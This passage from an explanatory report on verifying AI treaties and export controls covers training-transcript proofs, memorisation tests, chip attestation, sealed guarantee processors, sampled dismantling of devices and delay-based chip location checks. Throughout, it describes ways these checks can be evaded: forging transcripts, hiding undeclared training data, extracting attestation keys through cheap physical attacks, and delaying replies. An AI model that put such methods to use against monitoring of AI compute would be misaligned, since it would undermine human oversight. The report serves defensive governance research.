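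Shavit also left open how the facility would recognise a false transcript. He defined this problem, which he called proof-of-training-transcript, and acknowledged that nobody had a method that was both efficient and provably hard to fool.

### Testing what a model remembers

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) worked on part of that problem, confirming that a model learned from the declared data. Rerunning a whole transcript would take as much compute as the original training, so they looked for tests that could cover every segment with less compute.

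One test relies on the fact that a model performs unusually well on examples it has just seen. For an example d, they define memorisation as

average loss on examples kept out of training − loss on d.

If the transcript is true, memorisation of a segment's data should jump at the checkpoint right after that segment and then slowly fade. Choi and colleagues found this pattern in a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 that they trained for 18,000 steps, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also found it in Pythia, a family of published models whose data order is public. The pattern was clearer in larger models but weaker towards the end of training.

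Their other tool limits a forger's choices. The Prover hashes every example, combines the hashes with a short number of its own and hashes the result. A public algorithm uses this final hash as the seed to generate the initial weights and the order of the data. Changing one bit of one example produces a completely different order. The Prover therefore can't choose examples to push the weights in a convenient direction at a particular step, because it doesn't know what the weights will be when the model trains on those examples.

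Choi and colleagues then tried the tests on false transcripts:

| False transcript | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Two separate runs presented as one | Detected: the weights jump, and the model lacks the expected memory of earlier data |
| Invented checkpoints | Detected by the memorisation test on 1% of the data |
| Some declared data never used | Flagged by the memorisation test, even when the Prover had left out only 5% of a segment |
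| Undeclared data added | Missed by the memorisation test, but detectable by rerunning the right segment |

The new tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the training run, not counting any reruns. But the last row describes the violation that an agreement would most often need to detect. A memorisation test can't reveal secret training on forbidden data, because the Verifier doesn't know which examples to test. In the experiment, rerunning a segment exposed the addition of 50% more ordinary web text or 5% of computer code. If the Prover spreads additions over much of the run, a few random reruns should find one. A large addition in a single segment moves the weights suspiciously far, but a modest addition in a few segments would go undetected.

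Choi and colleagues say their tests also can't yet detect hidden backdoors (secret triggers that change a model's behaviour) or copyright violations. Another limitation is that the seed requires the dataset to exist before training starts. In reinforcement learning, a model generates much of its data during the run by attempting tasks. This is a large gap because developers of leading models now rely heavily on reinforcement learning.

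### What reruns expose and what the tolerance hides

A rerun needs exactly the files that the Prover most wants to protect. Jia and colleagues proposed "lazy verification" for private data, in which the Prover publishes only hashes and reveals examples when the Verifier asks for them. This protects less than it seems to. If the Verifier reruns a share q of the steps in each of E passes through the data, it should expect to see a share

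1 − (1 − q)^E

of all the examples. With 200 passes, as in their experiments, rerunning just 1% of each pass reveals about 87% of the dataset. A language model that goes through its data once would reveal only 1%, but every rerun also starts from a complete set of weights, and a checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as valuable to a rival as the finished model. Choi and colleagues simply assumed a Verifier that could be given everything and would keep it secret. Between rival states, the reruns would have to take place in something like Shavit's trusted facility. It would need hardware similar to the Prover's, which may be rare or proprietary.

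Secrecy would not fix the problem with the tolerance, δ. If δ is zero, honest Provers fail because of rounding. If it is large enough for every honest Prover to pass, it also lets slightly false records pass, and small differences can add up over thousands of steps. Researchers later forged proofs that passed the early schemes. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) attributes the weakness to the tolerance and to checking only the largest updates, since a forger who knows which segments look suspicious can prepare for the check. It also cites a finding by Congyu Fang and colleagues that a provably secure scheme would first require progress on hard open problems in learning theory.

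### Making forgery unprofitable

Zhao and colleagues respond with a protocol that aims only to ensure that nobody earns more by cheating. It is designed for blockchain networks that pay people to train models. The network assigns the random seeds that the Prover must use, and the Verifier reruns randomly chosen stages. A Prover that skips more of the work is more likely to be caught and has a larger expected penalty. As the number of passes E grows, the computation needed for checking, as a share of the computation needed for training, falls roughly in proportion to (log E)/E, or in proportion to 1/E if the Prover pays a deposit. In the protocol of Jia and colleagues, this share stays constant.

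They describe the seeds as replacing the tolerance, but acknowledge in a footnote that machines may still round differently. They therefore propose using high precision and a much narrower tolerance, too small to allow any "meaningful" attack.

A verifier who is paid for catching cheats has little reason to check when almost nobody cheats, so Zhao and colleagues add a game to the protocol that rewards real checking even then. International inspectors might also be tempted to skip checks after years of clean results.

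The economic argument doesn't transfer easily to a treaty. A contractor cheats to save computing costs, so the network can estimate those savings and set a penalty that exceeds them. But no deposit is likely to deter a state that wants a forbidden model. Random checks of assigned stages would still be useful.

### Controlling the numerical noise

Engineers can also try to remove the noise. Some methods prescribe the order of the arithmetic, and others log how the original computer rounded so that the Verifier can reproduce its results. *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods can make training more expensive or force developers to change how they train. In its comparison, exact replay added 4.75 times as much computation as the paper's own approach, which measures the noise instead of removing it.

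OVIG checks contractors who adapt an existing model for a client. Before the work starts, the client runs the declared procedure on several types of chip and uses the differences in gradients to set a boundary for the variation expected from honest training. The contractor then trains the model and commits to its checkpoints before anyone chooses which segments to check. A committee reruns the chosen segments and rejects any whose gradient differences fall outside the boundary. Su and colleagues compare gradients because later operations in a training step can shrink the effect of cheating on the weights. They examine the whole distribution of differences because an average can hide a large change to a few weights.

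None of the attacks tested on language, image and diffusion models succeeded, including one designed with full knowledge of the boundary. That attack defeated each of three earlier methods, including proof-of-learning, in at least one setting. The contractor can keep as few as one checkpoint every 2,000 steps, and the checks added 14.3% to the computation. Honest segments wrongly failed less than 0.5% of the time when the setup stayed the same, and at most 1.1% of the time when the committee reused a boundary for different data or chips.

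Su and colleagues solve an easier problem than the one arms control poses. In their setting, the client already knows the data and the initial model, most committee members are honest, and the data is not kept private during a dispute. In a treaty, the data and initial model would be the Prover's secrets, and calibrating the boundary would require the Verifier, or a facility it trusts, to run the Prover's training code before the real run began.

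### A signed record of every update

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) moves the reruns onto the Prover's own machines. Its system is meant to let researchers check published claims about training without repeating it. The software runs alongside the training program and adds an entry to a signed chain after every update. Each entry commits to the batch of data and to the model's state before and after the update. The software also picks about 1% of updates at random and replays them immediately.

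Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the software first compresses them. It multiplies each table of weights by a fixed matrix to produce a much smaller table, called a sketch, and hashes that. Liu and Sharma prove that a change which leaves the sketch intact must alter many weights, which makes the change easier for a replay to detect.

Liu and Sharma tested the system on language models with between 100 million and 2 billion parameters. In the 2-billion-parameter run, on two chips, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. The system detected added, removed and substituted data with near certainty at the levels that earlier research had found sufficient to corrupt a model, whereas Choi and colleagues' tests could not reliably detect additions. Deliberate attempts to change the model without disturbing the sketch failed unless they also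 badly damaged the model. Because the software commits to each batch as the run uses it, the dataset does not have to be complete in advance, although Liu and Sharma tested only ordinary language-model training.

This arrangement is much better for the Prover because the certificate does not reveal the training method. The Verifier can check the certificate on a single processor core without rerunning anything. If the Prover used undeclared data, the certificate shows this without revealing the data. The certificate covers only one run, so finding a second run on other chips would still require something like Shavit's snapshots and inspections.

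The Verifier also has to trust the software that signs the chain, which runs on a computer the Prover controls. Liu and Sharma protect this software by scrambling its code, and they state as an engineering assumption that the Prover can't imitate, extract or alter it. That may be enough for a public leaderboard of research models, but a government could spend months reverse-engineering the software in private. A treaty would therefore need a stronger basis for trusting the signatures, such as an attestation from the chip itself.

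## Evidence from trusted chips and sealed enclosures

A signature on a training record is harder to forge if the signing key never leaves the chip. Confidential computing keeps the key in a protected part of the chip, out of reach of the machine's owner. Cloud companies already rent out machines that work this way, and Nvidia has offered the feature on its leading AI chips since the H100, so Harack and colleagues think verification based on it could start quickly.

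### How attestation works

Suppose the Verifier wants to know that a machine in the Prover's data centre is running a program that both parties have agreed on.

1. During manufacture, the chip maker places a secret signing key in the chip. It also issues a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip of that model.
2. When the machine starts, the hardware hashes the code it loads, including the chip's firmware. Engineers call this hash a measurement.
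3. The Verifier sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs the number and the measurement together. This signed statement is the attestation. Because the number is new each time, the Prover can't hand over an attestation it saved last month.
4. The Verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the hash of the agreed program. It also checks whether the manufacturer has revoked the key, for example because someone stole it.

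The measurement won't match if the Prover has changed even one line of the program. If everything matches, the Verifier can send an encrypted secret test that only the attested program can decrypt.

In an AI server, an ordinary processor decides what work to send to the AI chip, so the Verifier needs an attestation from both. Each has its own key, and a weakness in either can make the evidence unreliable.

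Attestation links a record to the machine that produced it, which a hash alone cannot do. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "workload certificates", in which a chip signs a statement of which code and data produced a model, or which model produced an output. A Prover could still delete an inconvenient certificate or never make one. The paper suggests preventing this with secure boot, which lets a chip run only firmware that an approved party has signed. If that firmware issued a certificate for everything the chip did, the Prover couldn't leave anything out. Recognising weights or data that the Prover has disguised is still an unsolved problem.

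### Who is hiding what from whom

Chip makers developed confidential computing for customers who rent machines. A hospital, for example, might want to analyse patient records on a cloud company's server without letting the company read them. In AI verification, the machine's owner is usually the Prover, who already knows its own data. Confidential computing then hides the Prover's data from the Verifier, who receives only the attestation and the agreed result. It can also hide the Verifier's test questions from the Prover, and it is supposed to stop the Prover from altering the program.

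Verification requires stronger hardware security than commercial use does. A cloud company that broke into its own servers would risk its business for one customer's data. A Prover that wants to hide a forbidden training run has a much stronger motive to tamper with the hardware, and has the machine in its own building for years.

Both parties also have to trust the manufacturer. *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (Bellemare, 2024) lists this among the serious limitations of current TEEs (trusted execution environments, the protected parts of chips). Flashbots' *ZTEE2 Supply Chains* explains that the Verifier must know both that the hardware has the advertised protections and that the signing key belongs to that hardware. The usual evidence that the key belongs to the hardware is a certificate from the manufacturer, but the Verifier couldn't tell if the manufacturer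 had certified a key held in ordinary software. The manufacturer also signs the firmware, so it could send out an update that makes the chip misreport its work.

A government might order its chip companies to issue false certificates or build in hidden functions. If China were checking American data centres that use Nvidia chips, its evidence would depend on certificates from an American company. If China used Nvidia chips to prove its own compliance, it would worry about hidden functions, a suspicion Chinese authorities have already raised about Nvidia. The United States would face the same two problems with Chinese-made chips.

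### Cheap attacks on expensive protections

Bellemare warned in 2024 that trusted execution environments were not secure against physical attack. In autumn 2025, academic researchers published three such attacks on widely used Intel and AMD server processors, called Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. The equipment cost about $50 for Battering RAM and less than $1,000 for each of the others. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered attestation keys, which let the researchers forge attestations that passed the normal checks. TEE.fail also let them make AI work appear to have Nvidia's protection when it did not, because Nvidia's scheme relies on the processor next to the AI chip.

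All three attacks require physical access to the server. Intel and AMD replied that they did not design these products to resist physical attacks of this kind. That position is defensible for a cloud company that keeps strangers out of its buildings, but it offers a Verifier very little, because in a treaty the Prover controls the building.

The attacks fit an older pattern of breaks in security hardware. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security component in 2020 despite its high security certification. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related security hardware. Some products have improved, and iPhones are much harder to break into than they were in the early 2010s. But Baker and colleagues think the relevant security features of current and next-generation AI chips are unlikely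 to be robust. Chip companies compete on speed and release dates, and they rarely invite leading outside laboratories to attack their designs. The specialists Baker and colleagues interviewed often recommended a separate region of the chip used only for security, which Nvidia's AI chips lacked.

A chip maker can correct some firmware faults with an update, but it usually can't correct a hardware flaw after manufacture. This is a particular problem when the same chip does the work and checks it, because the parties can't replace a faulty checker without replacing the computer too. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

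### Why inspectors come back in

Besides attestation, the July 2025 design by Harack and colleagues assumes that both parties inspect all the hardware and then monitor it continuously. The inspection establishes which machines are present and how they are connected, and the monitoring shows whether anyone has opened one since. Baker and colleagues suggest using tamper-evident cameras, which would record an attacker who handled a server even briefly.

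These precautions burden the Prover, which wanted confidential computing partly to keep inspectors and cameras out. They also don't stop attacks made before a chip reaches the monitored room. A Verifier that has tracked the chip since it left the factory can be more confident that nobody has tampered with it than one that first sees it in a server rack.

Harack and colleagues also suggest collecting a second set of commitments from devices on the network cables. Forging the chip's signature wouldn't alter those commitments if the network devices use different keys and come from a different supplier. A Prover would then have to deceive both systems consistently.

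### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

Some researchers want to build hardware for verification from the start. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a study commissioned by Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, develops a concept from co-author David Dalrymple. The device, called a flexHEG, places an AI chip and its memory in a sealed enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor.

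The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world. It can read the data and instructions passing in either direction, encrypt them and sign statements about them. Suppose a training run uses 10,000 enclosures. Each guarantee processor counts the operations of its own AI chip and sends the count over an encrypted link. The processors can then produce a joint statement that the run stayed below the limit, and the Verifier sees only that statement, not the exact total.

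If someone tries to open or drill into the enclosure, sensors trigger a circuit that erases the secrets on both chips, including the signing key. Designers could also make the circuit destroy the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses. The circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could set it off remotely.

The enclosure's required strength depends on what the Prover promises. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that a tamper-evident enclosure is sufficient for claims about past work. A covert adversary won't open many enclosures if inspectors are likely to notice. A promise never to train above a limit requires a stronger enclosure, because a Prover that has decided to leave the agreement no longer cares whether inspectors find broken seals. The enclosure would then have to disable the chip before the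 Prover could bypass the limit.

Sealing an AI chip is harder than sealing the small security modules that banks use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) points out that AI chips produce far more heat, which has to escape without weakening the enclosure. They also exchange huge amounts of data with neighbouring chips, and *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) identifies these connections through the enclosure as another obstacle. Engineers must protect every opening for a cable or coolant pipe.

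False alarms could be expensive too. If a data centre had 100,000 enclosures and each raised one false alarm every ten years, there would be about 27 a day. Destroying a $30,000 chip each time would cost about $800,000 a day. Erasing the key would be cheaper, but the Verifier would still need a safe way to put the chip back into service. Petrie and Aarne's 25 design requirements include keeping false alarms rare and allowing normal maintenance.

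The processor's firmware could also enforce rules. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the chip could stop working unless it installs an approved update about every three months. The approval could come from the owner alone or from a group of states. Updates would let the parties change the rules without replacing the hardware, but they might also let foreign governments shut down the Prover's computers. A version that only verified compliance would not give other states this power. Baker and colleagues describe another compromise, in which a known set of the Prover's own chips approves each licence. The Verifier watches those chips, so it learns about every approval, but it can't refuse one.

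### What could be ready, and when

Petrie and Aarne compare four ways of adding these functions.

| Change | Main advantage | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Software on the server's ordinary processors | Quickest to deploy | Relies on the security already in the hardware |
| New firmware for existing chips | Harder to replace than software | Needs the manufacturer's help and is hard to audit on a proprietary chip |
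| Extra or replacement components in existing servers | Works with chips already in use | Easier for an attacker to separate from the AI chip |
| Parts built into new chips or circuit boards | Best security and access to data | Takes years and can't help existing chips |

The companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were working on the software option when Petrie and Aarne wrote. The option Petrie and Aarne consider promising for outside developers is to replace the network interface controller, which connects a server to other machines, with a guarantee processor. This processor would control the AI chip's data path, so the parties wouldn't have to trust what happens inside the AI chip.

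Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to redesign their chips with the parts built in. Older chips would then remain useful for leading AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making 3.7 to 7.9 years in total. Even if manufacturers had started in April 2025, when the proposal was written up, older chips would have remained important until at least the end of 2028. Petrie and Aarne wanted large-scale deployment by 2027, which only a retrofit could plausibly have achieved.

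Petrie and colleagues expected demand for secure chips to come from companies that want to protect their models and from US export controls. The second source has weakened because the US government announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the export framework they had in mind. Companies still have good reasons to want secure chips, but a chip that protects an American company's data centre from thieves would not necessarily satisfy the Chinese government.

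### Sealed against its owner

The enclosure prevents the Prover from stealing the signing key or altering the guarantee processor, but it also prevents the Prover from seeing everything the processor does. This is a risk because the processor can read the Prover's weights, code and customer data. If its builder added a hidden memory or a way to send signals out, the processor could store or leak the Prover's most valuable secrets without the Prover noticing.

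The Prover can't check the device by opening its enclosure, because that erases the secrets and takes the device out of service. Tests from outside may miss a function that stays inactive until it receives a particular signal. Nuclear inspectors faced a similar difficulty with information barriers, but those measure a warhead for a few minutes, while a guarantee processor would handle secret data all day for several years.

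An open design partly solves this problem. Petrie and colleagues want the whole device to be open source and suggest starting from OpenTitan and Caliptra, two open designs for security hardware. Experts from both sides would review each design decision and investigate any that the designers couldn't justify. Public review should also find ordinary mistakes, which a rival could exploit just as well as a deliberate backdoor.

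However, as with the British-Norwegian information barrier, someone still has to check that the factory followed the published design. Baker and colleagues list checking whether a scan of a finished chip matches the code that describes its design as an unsolved research problem. Chips made with older technology are easier to scan, which gives the parties a reason to choose them.

### Building it together on an old production line

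Older factories are good enough to make sensors and simple data recorders. Harack and colleagues suggest that rivals could produce these devices there together, with both sides watching the process. They consider joint production of a leading-edge chip an open problem.

The argument for off-chip mechanisms, meaning verification hardware outside the AI chip, is strong. Harack and colleagues think that a serious effort could design, build and deploy some of these in as little as several months. New on-chip mechanisms would take years and might require active help from Nvidia or Huawei. If inspectors found a flaw in an external device, the parties could replace it without discarding the AI chips.

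The Prover can also restrict an external device's communications. Baker and colleagues propose physical limits on how much the device can send and what its messages may contain. A recorder that sends a few hashes over one cable is easier to restrict than a guarantee processor that handles all of an AI chip's traffic.

However, an external device can observe less of what the chip does. Baker and colleagues consider on-chip mechanisms the most transparent option because these mechanisms examine the code and data directly, whereas anyone measuring from outside has to infer what the chip did. The guarantee processor falls between the two. It can follow the AI chip's work closely only if it keeps up with a very fast data stream, so an old production line may not be good enough to make every version of it.

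### Taking some of the devices apart

Joint production doesn't prove that every finished device is honest, because someone might alter a few during assembly or shipping. The parties can dismantle a random sample and compare the contents with the design. Suppose 5 devices in a batch of 100 have been altered, and inspectors take apart 20. The chance that they miss all five is

(80 × 79 × 78 × 77 × 76) / (100 × 99 × 98 × 97 × 96) ≈ 0.32.

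The first fraction in this product, 80/100, is the chance that one altered device is among the 80 left intact. The next, 79/99, is the chance that a second one is also among them, and so on. The inspectors therefore have only a 68% chance of finding an altered device. To raise this to 95%, they would have to destroy 45 of the 100 devices.

| Altered devices | Batch size | Devices dismantled | Chance of missing them all |
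| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 100 | 20 | 32% |
| 5 | 100 | 45 | 4.6% |
| 500 | 10,000 | 59 | 4.8% |
| 5 | 10,000 | 59 | 97% |

Inspecting a small sample from a large batch can reveal widespread tampering, but it is very unlikely to find five altered devices among 10,000. If those five devices are counters that each hide the work of one AI chip, the Prover gains very little, because a large training run needs thousands of chips. But five are more than enough if one stolen key can sign false statements for many other machines.

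Sampling also helps the Verifier more than the Prover. The Verifier mostly fears large-scale fraud, which a small sample can detect. The Prover fears espionage, and a single altered device in the right server might leak a valuable model. Dismantling devices at random can deter a rival that would suffer badly if inspectors found a hidden transmitter, but it can't guarantee the Prover that none exists.

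The calculation also assumes that inspectors recognise an altered device when they dismantle it. If they notice only half of the altered devices they examine, the chance of missing all five in the first example rises from 32% to 59%. *Destructive Hardware Trojan Detection Protocol Brainstorming*, a discussion on the Flashbots forum, warns that the analysis is very hard because even a subtle change can let information leak from the chip. It suggests testing the inspectors by mixing in some deliberately altered chips. If they miss those, there is little reason to trust their verdict on the rest. Someone would register the whole batch and commit in advance to which chips are altered, and then the batch would be shuffled using a public source of random numbers.

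The same discussion covers false accusations. An inspector who has destroyed a chip may claim it had a backdoor, and the owner can no longer show otherwise. It may also be impossible to prove which chip the fragments came from, if the chip was identified by a secret that dismantling destroyed. Having engineers from both parties watch the work would reduce this risk, but they would still need to agree on what the images show.

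### Following the chip through the factory

If inspectors could verify the whole manufacturing process, they would have less to check in the finished chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers et al., 2026) examines the threats from design to finished chip and the available countermeasures, and concludes that no single technique provides sufficient protection. Malicious changes can enter through design blocks bought from another company, during fabrication, or during packaging, and the owner can't repair them after the chip is deployed.

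They recommend several independent layers of protection, with the strictest checks on the chips whose failure would do the most damage. A processor that signs evidence for a treaty would need much more scrutiny than one that controls a cooling fan. To get around the industry's secrecy, they propose neutral verification bodies and ways to share production data without exposing all of it.

Neutral bodies would need real access to several companies, because most chip designers don't own factories and rely on foreign ones, especially for the most advanced products. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025), from the US standards agency NIST, considers what happens when several participants in this supply chain work together against the customer. If a treaty relied on the factory's word that the design was unchanged and the designer's word that the factory had followed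 it, the two companies could defeat both checks by colluding. A government can get them to collude more easily when both are under its authority.

Ilhan and colleagues aim to make trust in hardware measurable. This goal is more modest than certainty and probably the right one, because two rivals who might never agree that a chip is free of backdoors could still agree on which attacks a set of checks would detect and how often.

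### Is a chip that both sides trust worth seeking?

In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) cite the findings of Ilhan and colleagues as a reason to avoid needing a processor that both parties trust. In their design for recording a data centre's traffic, each party relies on its own processors and can observe what the other's are doing. They accept that transparent designs and supply chains could add further protection, but they don't want the system to depend on it.

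This is the better option for an agreement that has to start soon. The parties could begin without building a joint factory, solving the scanning problem or agreeing on whether to trust Nvidia. A single newly discovered flaw also would not discredit all the evidence.

One reason to keep working on a trusted chip is that limited success would still be useful. Petrie and colleagues note that even prototype quantities of internationally verifiable hardware would allow exercises such as testing a model without revealing it. Dismantling 45 devices to gain confidence in the other 55 would be absurd for a commercial data centre, but it might be acceptable for a small audit facility. Companies could also use the technology before any treaty exists. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that it would protect intellectual property and make AI easier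 to adopt where security is a concern. They recommend a publicly funded, open research programme because the necessary tools don't yet exist.

A trusted chip could also work in places that inspectors don't know about. A recorder on the cables of a declared data centre can't monitor an undeclared one, but a sealed chip that blocks forbidden work would apply the rule wherever it is installed. This is the most ambitious use of the technology, and it needs the strongest enclosure, because the Prover can attack the chip in private for as long as it likes. Petrie and colleagues also acknowledge that a state able to produce AI chips could leave the agreement gradually by making new ones without the enclosure. The parties would therefore still have to monitor the factories and track the chips that leave them.

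## Checking where chips are, and the dispute over Nvidia's H20

The United States restricts exports of the most advanced chips to China, so it already has to keep track of chips after they leave the factory. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that smugglers had taken computers containing its chips into China, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). He blamed a supply chain in which customers resell the chips to other customers, who then resell them again. Officials who enforce export controls need to know whether a chip is where its owner says it is, just as inspectors would under an agreement between rivals.

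AI Frontiers' *Can "Location Verification" Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that GPS can't reliably locate chips because its signals can be forged and often can't get through a data centre's walls. The leading alternative is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a message.

### Measuring distance with a clock

The Verifier sets up landmark servers, which are computers at known places. A server sends the chip a fresh random number to sign, as in attestation, and notes how long the signed reply takes to arrive. Since the signal had to travel both ways,

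distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2.

Light travels about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives 10 milliseconds after the request came from at most 300 × 10 / 2 = 1,500 km away. In Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*, an engineer at the chip company Rambus says internet messages travel at about two-thirds the speed of light. At that speed, about 200 km per millisecond, the same reply came from at most 1,000 km away.

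Suppose a chip's owner declares that it is in southern Malaysia, and a server in nearby Singapore gets a reply from the chip in 10 milliseconds. The chip can't be in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, because a reply from there would take 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light.

A cautious Verifier should calculate a chip's maximum possible distance using the speed of light, since no connection is faster. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) warn in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that a smuggler with an unusually fast connection could make a chip seem closer than it is. This would defeat a limit based on ordinary internet speeds.

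The stricter limit is harder for honest owners to meet because real networks are slow. Cables take detours and equipment adds delay, so internet delays are not directly proportional to distance (*BFT-PoLoc*, 2024). In an example from the forum post *AI Compute Governance: Verifying AI Chip Location*, a signal takes 0.03 milliseconds to travel each kilometre, six times as long as in a straight fibre.

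| Round-trip time | Limit at light speed | Limit at fibre speed | Reach of the slow network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | 17 km |
| 6 ms | 900 km | 600 km | 100 km |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | 167 km |

If the nearest forbidden territory is 900 km from a server, the server can accept only replies that arrive within 6 milliseconds. An honest chip on the slow network would then have to be within 100 km of the server to pass. The Verifier therefore needs many servers, or honest Provers will keep failing.

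### What each party gains, and what the clock assumes

A Prover can make a chip look farther away by delaying its reply, but it can't make the reply arrive sooner than light allows. The rule should therefore require a chip to prove that it is near an approved place. If the rule only forbade chips from appearing near a banned place, a Prover could cheat by answering slowly.

The Verifier learns that a certain key answered from within a certain distance, but nothing about the model, the code or the customers' data. The check is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the servers. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, called delay-based schemes the most promising approach.

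But the clock measures the distance to the signing key, and the Verifier has to assume that the key is still inside the chip. Researchers have extracted such keys from server processors. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by the physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, though only in small tests.

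The servers have to be honest too, since anyone who controls one can falsify its measurements. *BFT-PoLoc* describes a protocol that tolerates some dishonest servers by reporting a larger uncertainty in the chip's location. Rival states could also each run their own servers and rely only on those.

A chip in a crate can't respond to a location check. This is a serious gap because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, smuggling typically happens in transit. A stolen chip would never respond from its declared site. The Verifier would eventually become suspicious, but only if it had a register showing that the chip existed and where it should be.

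### Inspectors, cameras and chips sent back by courier

Avellar and Grunewald compare this method with others that the US Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, could introduce within about a year. The ratings below are theirs.

| Check | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On-site inspection | High | Invasive | Expensive and labour-intensive |
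| Fixed video cameras | Medium | Relatively invasive, but only during setup | Staged or AI-generated video |
| Live video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Relatively invasive | Depends on the site's own staff |
| Return of randomly chosen chips | High | Relatively invasive | Needs a register and trained staff to receive the chips |
| Delay-based check | High | Not invasive | Cannot see chips in shipping or storage |

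These ratings are for catching smugglers, and Avellar and Grunewald count a check as useful if it makes evasion more expensive. A state with its own chip laboratories would be much harder to catch, especially with a check that depends on a key.

Even on-site inspection can fail against ordinary criminals. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The alleged scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas of servers already sent to China, while one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking the credentials of everyone present and confirming that the equipment works. They add that a signed reply from a running chip would be stronger evidence than a serial number, which can be forged.

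Video is cheaper than a visit. The auditor can make it harder to fake by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as hold up a code or open a particular rack. Fixed cameras can film each other, so that anyone who interferes with one appears in another's footage.

The most unusual idea is the return request, in which the Bureau would pick a serial number at random and the owner would have perhaps 24 to 48 hours to deliver that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. In one study of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year because of faults, so removing a few more should not disrupt a data centre much. Return requests would be harder to arrange between rival states, because the Verifier would examine the chip in private and the Prover would then have to put it back into a sensitive computer.

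Avellar and Grunewald suggest running delay checks continuously and sending inspectors or asking for video when something looks wrong. The combination makes sense because a replica server can't sign a reply, and an inspector may notice that a chip that seems to be answering isn't there. But inspectors need access. Huang testified that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer, after inspectors failed to gain access to some of its shipments. He also said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and the company says it complies with export rules. A blocked inspection is a good reason to stop selling, but it doesn't show where the earlier chips went.

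### The dispute over the H20

In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require location verification for advanced AI chips that leave the United States. Representatives from both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. In July, a White House AI plan also called on the government to explore location features, as Transformer reported. Chinese officials, whose country's companies used the chips, were following this debate.

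Nvidia designed the H20, a less powerful chip, for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. The US government blocked its sale in April 2025 and agreed in July to allow it again. On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20 and to supply documents. The regulator cited American lawmakers' demands for tracking features, and claims by American experts that Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It did not publish technical evidence of a backdoor.

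Nvidia denied that its chips had any backdoor that would let someone control or access them remotely. In August, its chief security officer argued publicly against building backdoors or kill switches into chips, because hackers could use them too. Even so, news agencies reported that month that Chinese authorities were discouraging companies from buying the H20 and that Nvidia had asked suppliers to pause production. The Chinese government also wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been its only motive.

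By December 2025, Nvidia had built a location feature. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* described it as optional software that would estimate a chip's position from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Nvidia planned to introduce it on its newer Blackwell chips and was exploring support for older ones. That same week, President Trump said he would allow exports to China of the H200, which is more powerful than the H20, but analysts doubted that the Chinese government would let companies buy it.

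Nvidia's denial could not settle the dispute because China had no way to rule out a hidden function in such a complex chip, and Nvidia could not guarantee what a future American law would require it to do. None of this shows that the H20 had a backdoor.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a US campaign group, argues that a software update could add location checks to the identity checks the chips already perform, without introducing new hardware vulnerabilities. This is a good answer to engineers who worry about extra circuits, but it is much less reassuring to a Chinese ministry, because it means an American company can give the chips a new reporting function after the sale.

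The suspicion that tracking would lead to remote shutdown also had some basis in American proposals. The same IAPS paper that recommended delay checks said that regulators could remotely lock down chips in restricted locations once the chips had other mechanisms available. Even if a location check can't disable chips, a Prover has to consider what the Verifier's government might add to it later.

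A treaty could avoid part of this problem by moving location verification out of the Verifier's chip. Harack and colleagues note that designers can add location verification to any hardware, and that the Prover can restrict that hardware's network access to exactly what the check needs. The parties could build a small signing device on an old production line and inspect it together. The check would then measure the distance to that device, so they would also need a seal or camera to show that it was still attached to the AI chips.

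### Where the law and the software stand

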